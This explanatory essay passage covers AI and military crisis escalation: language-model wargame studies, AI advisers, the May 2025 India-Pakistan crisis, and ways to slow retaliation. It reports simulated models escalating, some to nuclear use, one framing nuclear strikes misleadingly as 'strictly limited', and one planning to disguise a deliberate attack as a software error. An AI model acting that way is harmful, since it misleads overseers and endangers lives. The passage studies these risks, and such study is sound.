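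Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even in the runs that began with no conflict. They also tended to build up their forces against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues described some countries as dissatisfied with the world order, so even the neutral scenario contained what Richardson would have called grievance. They warned that their instructions probably affected the results. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones have superseded the three that Payne used. The experiments are better evidence that simulated crises can escalate than of how any current system would behave.

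League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), whose subtitle begins "We Don't Know", described another wargame with AI players, set in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. Finding the cause of escalation would mean changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the instructions, the scoring or the deadline. *Algorithmic Stability* describes how CSIS, a Washington think tank, used this kind of design with human players in early 2023. Experienced officials played randomised crisis games in which they knew different amounts about how far a rival had adopted AI.

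People would also have to play the same games, because a model's escalation is little evidence about machines if human experts would escalate in the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with simulated players run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was worded, and they barely distinguished between different kinds of opponent.

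*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a comparison with the opposite result. A human team playing China faced two American national security councils in a Taiwan crisis, one made up of people and the other of AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, and the China team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The team backed down against the human council, which had seemed more willing to act aggressively.

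The National Security Institute says that various factors may have shaped the decision to attack, and one game against each council is very thin evidence. But the result resembles GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games, where opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Someone who believes the spiral model would want a restrained machine, while someone who believes the deterrence model would worry that restraint invites attack. Lowering a system's reaction coefficient removes the danger of a spiral but can increase the danger of being attacked.

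### Machines that advise

Payne notes that no one proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war. Militaries are more likely to use such models as advisers. Rivera and colleagues point out that leaders could come to rely on the advice and carry it out with little thought, so that it would determine their decisions in practice. Automation bias led the Patriot crews to rely on their system in this way in 2003.

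People may be unable to check a machine's decision even when they have time. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, argues in an article on thinking machines that if a machine can't explain its reasons in a way people understand, they have no choice but to follow its decision. Language models do give reasons, but these can mislead. When GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, it described them as "strictly limited to military targets", which might reassure an officer reading it in a crisis even though the model was recommending nuclear war.

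The forecasts could similarly mislead a leader who used a model as an adviser. Before one of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini's assessment included a warning that its rival's earlier empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. A leader who read the whole assessment might have noticed the warning, but one who had time only for the prediction would have missed it.

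The AI council in the Taiwan game ignored some questions altogether. A human staff would have noticed the missing answers, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to catch. Payne's and Rivera's simulations can't measure how often officers would accept such an answer, because the models' choices took effect without anybody's approval.

### Evidence from wartime

Militaries now use AI advice in combat. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* cites American officials who said that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's model Claude were both widely used during a bombing campaign in 2026. It says it was unclear whether either system played a part in a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, where most of the victims were children.

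The same article describes a dispute over how much control people should keep. Anthropic reportedly insisted that the military never use its software for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pentagon officials reportedly wanted to use it as they wished, and threatened to bar the company from government work.

This account shows that decision support has reached the battlefield, but not that it made the war escalate. It also describes one side using software to attack, not two automated forces responding to each other. A faster campaign could still raise the danger by producing more mistakes. If planners approve 20 targets a day and 1% are mistakes, they will hit a wrong target about once every five days. If software lets them approve 100 a day with the same error rate, they will hit one about once a day, and the enemy will have five times as many mistakes to interpret. If they also spend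 less time on each target, the error rate may rise.

To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, how long people spent checking it, and how the other side understood each strike. They would also need to compare the fighting with similar fighting where the software wasn't used. The total number of strikes isn't enough evidence, because a government that has decided to fight harder may both bomb more and buy faster software.

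## How much time de-escalation needs and how it can be protected

A government can start a fight or retaliate on its own, but a ceasefire requires two governments to decide to stop at about the same time. Each has to make that decision without being sure what the other will do.

### The steps down

Calming a crisis takes at least five steps, and each side usually has to go through all of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Can automation shorten it? |
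|---|---|---|
| Notice | One side sees that the other has held back | Partly: sensors show that forces have stopped, but not for how long |
| Judge | Its leaders decide whether the restraint is sincere | Hardly: this depends on the rival's motives |
| Win consent | They bring round ministers, generals, allies and the public | No |
| Send | They tell the other side what they will do | Yes, though a message already takes only minutes |
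| See an answer | The other side holds back in return | Partly: sensors can confirm it, but the other side has to go through its own steps first |

Leaders are slow to notice that a rival has stopped attacking because the only sign is the absence of strikes. Suppose a rival that is still fighting strikes at random, on average every six hours, and leaders start with a 20% belief that it has stopped. They should raise that to 40% after six quiet hours, 65% after 12 and 93% after 24. One new strike would return it to zero. If strikes normally came every hour, four quiet hours would be as persuasive as 24 are here, but better sensors would not make the silence more convincing. The rival might also have paused only to reload.

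Retaliation involves little of this, so in a crisis both sides tend to react quickly but restrain themselves slowly. The same combination produced joint surges in the lagged arms-race equations.

### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to get through the early steps sooner. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension and names a small concession that the other can check. It makes the concession on schedule, without waiting for a promise, and invites the other side to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to show that it gains nothing by doing so, and then tries again. The first side never gives up the means to defend itself.

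The rival knows from the announcement what to look for, and keeping one's word several times is evidence of sincerity. Leaders can defend each concession at home because it is small.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested Osgood's plan with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against one of four fixed programs. One followed Osgood's plan, one made deceitful announcements, one copied the player's last move without announcing anything, and one cooperated half the time. Osgood's plan drew the most cooperation. In the last ten rounds all four programs cooperated without announcements, and by the end the difference had vanished. Announced concessions therefore seem to bring cooperation sooner, while steady cooperation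 without announcements eventually brings as much. The faster response is useful when time is short, but the players, unlike national leaders, did not have to persuade voters or generals.

Unilateral pauses in nuclear testing have had mixed results. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The United States kept testing, and he ended the pause after about 18 months.

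Both attempts took months, and neither began during a crisis. A Macmillan psychology textbook introduces the plan with the remark that conciliation is most needed, yet least likely, in times of anger or crisis.

### Leaving a blow unanswered

Game theory offers a reason to hold back even without a plan. In about 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, a rule that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It works well until somebody makes a mistake. If both players follow the rule and A hits B by accident, B hits back in the next round, A hits back in the round after that, and the retaliation continues indefinitely, although neither wanted a fight.

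An exchange of blows eventually ends if each side leaves some of them unanswered. If each side ignores a share q of the blows it receives, a mistaken blow draws one reply with probability 1 − q, a second with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The average number of further blows is the sum of these probabilities, (1 − q)/q. The last column below assumes that each side also has a 1% chance of hitting by mistake whenever the other has just cooperated.

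| Share of blows ignored | Further blows after one mistake | Rounds in which each side hits, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | No end | 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 33% | 2 | 3% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% |

A little forgiveness prevents most of the damage, but too much invites attack. If a deliberate blow gains the attacker 2 points and retaliation takes away 3, the attacker comes out ahead on average once the victim ignores more than a third of blows. The victim also has to ignore blows unpredictably, or the attacker will strike only when it expects no retaliation. A government would find it hard to tell the public that it had left a deadly strike unanswered because of a random draw.

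A strike that looks like an accident is easier to forgive. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan after a malfunction. India took two days to admit it, and Pakistan protested but didn't fire back. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, points out that this happened in peacetime, and that the same accident during a crisis could have looked deliberate and prompted immediate retaliation.

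### Four days in May 2025

That crisis came three years later. The table uses Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. It draws mainly on the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) and a Reuters reconstruction in BusinessWorld, *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir; India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement |
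| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites it links to militants; Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May | India reports drone and missile attacks on 15 places; Pakistan denies making them |
| 8 May, morning | Indian drones attack air defences in Pakistan, including a radar in Lahore |
| Night of 8–9 May | Both sides apparently send more drones |
| 9 May, about 9.30 p.m. | US Vice President JD Vance urges India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to consider a way out; Modi doesn't commit himself |
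| 10 May, before dawn | India strikes at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad; Pakistan fires missiles and drones at Indian bases; each says the other went first |
| About 8 a.m. | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
| By about 8.30 a.m. | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
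| 9.15 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations rings his Indian counterpart on their hotline and doesn't get through to him |
| 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says there is no nuclear meeting |
| 1.15 p.m. | The two commanders speak briefly |
| 3.30 p.m. | They agree on a ceasefire, to begin at 5 p.m. |
| 5.25 p.m. | President Trump announces it |

Both governments tried to limit the fighting. India avoided military targets on 7 May and said its attack on 8 May matched Pakistan's drone attack in kind and intensity. But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so to Pakistanis India's response looked like new aggression. According to the Stimson Center, even Pakistanis who believed India may have thought that attacks on Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, went well beyond drones over smaller Indian towns. The daylight hours of 7 May were fairly quiet,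 which was also misleading, because the drones came that night. Fake recordings of Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat circulated, so a real concession would have needed checking.

On the last day, Pakistan by its own account answered the strike on Nur Khan in under three hours, while the ceasefire took more than six hours from the first call on the hotline. The hotline caused little of that delay, and a faster one would not have brought the ceasefire sooner, because India wanted to wait. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, later said that India chose its own time, and a Business Today headline quotes his reason for keeping Pakistan waiting: "We had not even executed half of our plans."

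Better information might even have prolonged the fighting. Munir and Rubio talked before Pakistan could have properly assessed what its missiles had hit, and the Stimson Center found no visual evidence of meaningful damage at Indian bases. Pakistan's generals may have felt they had restored deterrence simply by firing. If they had learned from software within minutes that the attack had largely failed, they might have wanted to attack again.

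### Who stopped it

The governments still disagree about who ended the fighting. Trump says the United States mediated, and as late as December 2026 he was claiming that a threat of 300% tariffs had worked, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Takes Credit For Ending 2025 India-Pak Military Conflict Again* (2026). Pakistan has thanked him. India denies that trade came up, and in Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* Chauhan says the two commanders decided the matter by themselves.

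In the most convincing account, from the Indian news site The Wire, the commanders worked out the details of the ceasefire without a mediator, but pressure from Washington got them talking. The order of events supports this, since Rubio spoke to Munir before Pakistan's commander first used the hotline.

Rubio also told each side that the other was ready to stop, so neither had to ask first. An official told Egypt Independent (2025) that Pakistan had received American "assurances" that India would keep to the ceasefire. A mediator can shorten the judging step by vouching for a rival's promise.

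Consent was easier to win because both governments could claim victory. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, reports a worry that these claims will make the next crisis harder to stop. Leaders who have told the public they won may feel obliged to match or outdo what they did last time.

### Forces that can wait and lines that stay open

Schelling's remedy, weapons that can survive an attack, gives a state more time to decide whether to retaliate. Such weapons are the most dependable way to protect that time, since they work without the rival's cooperation, but a state may refuse to build them because submarines and hardened silos are so expensive.

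Secure nuclear forces may give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis, but they may also make crises more frequent. In McClafferty's interviews, both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first in 2025, and that confidence encouraged them to take larger risks with conventional ones. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox.

A hotline shortens the time it takes to send a message, which leaves more time for the other steps, though it doesn't slow events themselves. This would have helped during the Cuban missile crisis. But a government can use a hotline to lie, and in some past crises India and Pakistan did not use theirs because each feared deception. A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

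The evidence on the hotline in 2025 is contradictory. Interviewees told McClafferty that both sides used it throughout the crisis. But BusinessWorld quotes military spokesmen from both countries who agree that India asked for a call after its strikes on 7 May and that Pakistan did not take one until 10 May. Their account is more specific and comes from the institutions that ran the line. It also fits what many interviewees said about the hotline's main limit, that commanders can settle the terms of a ceasefire only after political leaders have decided to stop.

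### Rules for accidents

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required their warships to keep a safe distance and signal their manoeuvres, and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. These rules slow the first step of a crisis, in which one side sees a strange movement and concludes that an attack has begun. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

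The article proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. A case from May 2025 shows why that might help. Rumours spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site, and the Indian air force denied it. In August 2026 Chauhan said that an Indian weapon had probably hit the hills by accident. According to Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026), India had sent munitions to circle over Sargodha, about 10 km from the hills, and look for radars. Each could search for about two hours and would come down somewhere if it found nothing.

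If Chauhan is right, a machine struck near some of Pakistan's most sensitive weapons although nobody had chosen the target. The two countries had promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, but that promise can't prevent an accidental strike by a weapon that comes down wherever its search ends. India also couldn't have explained an accident it didn't know about, so an incident agreement would need good records as well as a hotline.

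States have several reasons to refuse such an agreement. Information about how a system fails could help a rival defeat it or make its own systems more reliable. Outsiders can't see how autonomous a weapon is, so they can't check what its owner tells them. And a state could call a deliberate attack a software error, as one language model planned to do in Payne's simulated crises. Horowitz, who wrote the article, expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

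### Pauses and delegated authority

A built-in pause slows the reply itself. *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026) calls for "decision buffers" to slow action at critical moments in a crisis, but doesn't say how they would work. Nobody could force two armies to pause the way the exchange halted the E-Mini market for five seconds, so each army would have to trust the other to keep to the pause.

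A narrower rule seems more realistic. Machines could defend without a pause, but a person would have to approve any return fire. A ship has only seconds to shoot down a missile, though it can usually wait before firing back at whoever launched it. If this rule is too strict, a machine could fire back once and then need approval. In the earlier example, two systems each answered with 20% more force, and the exchange grew more than 200-fold in about a minute. With one automatic reply each, it would stop at 1.44 times its starting level until somebody approved more.

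A state might accept this rule even without a treaty, because the rule limits the damage its own faulty sensor can do. But the state might drop it in a war if it lost ships by waiting, and a rival could not tell, since the change would be a few lines of software.

Limits on delegated authority slow the decision to fire by reserving it for senior leaders. But leaders may delegate that decision because they fear an attack that would kill them or cut them off from their forces. The strike on Nur Khan could have added to that fear, since the base lies little more than a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Indian officers said they had not aimed at nuclear facilities, but a Pakistani leader might still conclude that local commanders should have authority to fire. A state can also promise central control and secretly issue different orders for wartime.

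### What states have promised

Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* does not list Russia among the states that have done so. The American-Chinese statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not bind later presidents. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not address the use of AI to produce the warnings that inform that decision.

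Horowitz suggests a wider agreement of this kind, which would let states use AI to recognise patterns in warning data but require them to keep a person in every launch decision. He expects insecure nuclear states to be the least willing to sign.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. It sets out voluntary standards for military AI in general. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia had joined by the end of 2024.

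In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A year later it passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. Such resolutions don't bind states. None of these commitments sets a minimum wait before a conventional force returns fire, whether a person or a machine gives the order.
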